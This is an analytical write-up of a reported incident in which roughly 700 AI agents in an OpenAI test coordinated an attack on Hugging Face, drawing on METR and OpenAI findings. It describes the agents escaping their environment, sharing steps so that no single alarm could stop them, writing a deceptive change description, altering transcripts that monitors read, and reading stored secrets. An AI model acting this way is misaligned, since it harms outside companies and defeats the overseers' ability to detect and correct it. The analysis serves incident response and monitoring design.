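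METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 gave this as one of their reasons, according to an AI classification that METR didn't have time to check closely. The agents mistakenly believed that OpenAI's scorer ran a check that would reject the answers they already had. It ran no such check, so they could have passed by submitting those answers.

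This is a problem for the first premise. Someone counting the steps from a software test to a break-in at another company would have had little reason to think of this route, since even the agents didn't have it in mind when they started.

### Twelve hundred agents

METR found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files, an average of nearly 600 an hour. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack. Among the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined.

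Sharing discoveries makes a long series of difficult steps much easier to complete. Suppose an attack has five steps, and an agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance of completing each one. The table shows the chance of completing all five if every agent tries each step once.

| Who is trying | Chance of completing all five steps |
| --- | --- |
| One agent | 1 in 1,000 trillion |
| 1,200 agents that share nothing | about 1 in 800 billion |
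| 1,200 agents that share every success | 17% |

When agents share their progress, one success at a step lets them all move on to the next, and the chance that at least one of 1,200 agents succeeds is 70%. The agents in July shared imperfectly and sometimes got in each other's way, but OpenAI reports that they went from running code on a single Hugging Face machine to administrator access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours.

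Some agents took steps that a blind search wouldn't keep, because the steps did nothing for the agents' own tasks. METR describes agents that agreed to experiments likely to ruin their chance of passing, because the results would help the others. One agent that was running low on budget passed its notes to another with the same task and far more time.

Cooperation between agents also makes it less likely that one timely alarm will stop an attack. Around 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped running at the same time, for reasons METR could not determine. The attack slowed, but other agents continued until Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July. If an alarm had stopped only the agent that set it off, the rest could have kept using everything it had posted. OpenAI has since been developing a way to stop every run of a given test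 or type of agent at once.

### How much the agents hid

The second premise held up fairly well, because people or monitoring tools noticed the agents three times before the break-in. The agents were easy to notice because the volume of their activity crashed the shared service, which led to the alert on 5 July. An outside commentary, *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, says the changes during training were "not that hidden" and argues that reasonable monitoring would have caught the problem.

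METR found that agents often reasoned about getting past automated security checks, but rarely about avoiding detection by people. The clearest examples of deceiving people were aimed at Hugging Face or other targets. In one, an agent wrote a harmless-sounding description for a harmful change to Hugging Face's software. OpenAI likewise found little evidence of attempts to deceive human reviewers.

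The incident tests persistence and cooperation more than concealment. An agent trying to steal quietly from its employer would have good reason not to post hundreds of messages an hour or crash a service the employer uses. The early warnings are therefore weak evidence that anyone would notice a careful agent.

METR's search for deception also had weaknesses. The records were so long that the investigators had to rely on AI agents to read most of them. For this they used GPT-5.6 Sol, which also ran about 5% of the agents under investigation. The investigators noticed that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent whose record it was reading, and in one case it failed to make clear that an agent had acted maliciously. METR did not catch it lying, but couldn't rule that out. A company that has a model check its own copies could have the same problem.

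### Checks that were missing together

OpenAI had several safeguards that might have caught the agents, but it had not extended all of them to its internal tests. According to OpenAI, monitors were reading the reasoning of models in many of its most advanced training runs and in most of its internal coding work. Those monitors weren't running on these tests, and neither were the automatic reviews and other protections that apply to customers' agents. These safeguards were nominally separate layers, but they were all missing because of the same gap in coverage. The independent controls that OpenAI later called for would also need to avoid sharing such a gap.

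The agents could also have checked one another by trying to tell a person what was happening. METR's search found between three and six agents that considered this, and none that did it. Some reasoned that reporting wasn't part of their task, or that they had no way to do it. A few refused to take part in the attack. In another case, an agent asked the others whether it should email an outside researcher for access to data, and dropped the idea when one of them objected. Some agents therefore still kept to some limits, but no person saw their objections.

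Several checks can also fail together if they rely on the same record. METR examined about 1,300 transcripts of what each agent thought and did, and found that agents had altered parts of at least 96 of them, or about 7%. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because METR's search missed at least one alteration that it knew about. All the alterations it found were small and obvious tests. The agents' preparations were still visible in the transcripts, and METR saw no case in which an agent managed to remove something already recorded.

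OpenAI, by contrast, says that no attempt it observed affected the logs that its scorers and monitors ultimately see. The two statements may be about different records or different attempts, and neither report explains the difference. METR hadn't seen OpenAI's report before publishing its own. METR thought a model checking the agents' work would probably have read the same kind of transcript METR was given, which would make the two statements harder to reconcile.

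Until someone resolves this, it is safer to assume that a capable agent may be able to alter the record of its actions. If every monitor reads that record, altering it could mislead all of them at once. The bookkeeping office could guard against this by comparing the agent's record with the bank's list of payments, which the agent can't change.

### Time to act

The warnings in May, June and early July all came well before the critical detection point. The June alert came two weeks before the break-in. The second half of the fourth premise, that someone acts on the alarm, failed.

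The agents escaped again on 8 July, but OpenAI reports no further alert until 19 July, six days after the break-in had ended. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI's monitoring failed to alert the researchers running the test. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer worried about its own data.

The alert on 19 July came too late to protect Hugging Face, but by then the agents were attacking OpenAI's own systems, and there was still time to limit that damage.

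| Time on 19 July (UTC) | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 12:03 | A monitoring tool raised the alert |
| 14:43 | Agents read 956 entries from a store of passwords and other secrets |
| 15:59 | Agents gained full control of a machine outside their test environment |
| 17:37 | Responders began stopping the test runs |

A response within an hour, roughly what OpenAI's later targets allow, could have come before the agents read the secrets. Stopping everything took much longer. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work using that family of experimental models, but it found and shut down one more version on 29 July.

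OpenAI's three automated alerts all came on weekends (27 June, 5 July and 19 July), and the break-in at Hugging Face began on a Saturday. There is no sign that the agents chose these days. Hugging Face says in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it has since improved its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

### What newer safeguards might have done

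According to OpenAI, the monitoring of reasoning that it had in place by late August would have detected the first relevant activity and paged its security team more than a day before the break-in. Checking this estimate was outside METR's scope. For its investigation of the incident, OpenAI adjusted its monitors to recognize the kinds of behaviour that had occurred. If the estimate is based on monitoring with those adjustments, the monitoring may do less well against an attack that looks different.

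OpenAI also tested its models under the conditions in which customers use them. With ChatGPT's instructions and software, the models could become more than 100 times less likely to attack systems outside their task. A 100-fold reduction would have left about seven of the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face. Seven agents would have found fewer weaknesses and had fewer others to learn from, but any one of them could still have posted a way in for the rest to use.

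A day's warning would be enough if OpenAI responded within an hour. But the staff who received the June alert had two weeks to act, so an earlier alert would have helped only if they had decided differently. They might have done so under OpenAI's new rule, which is to pause after a severe alert unless the alert proves false. The June alert was real and the responders had traced it to its source, so the rule would have given them a reason to stop the run if someone had rated the alert as severe.
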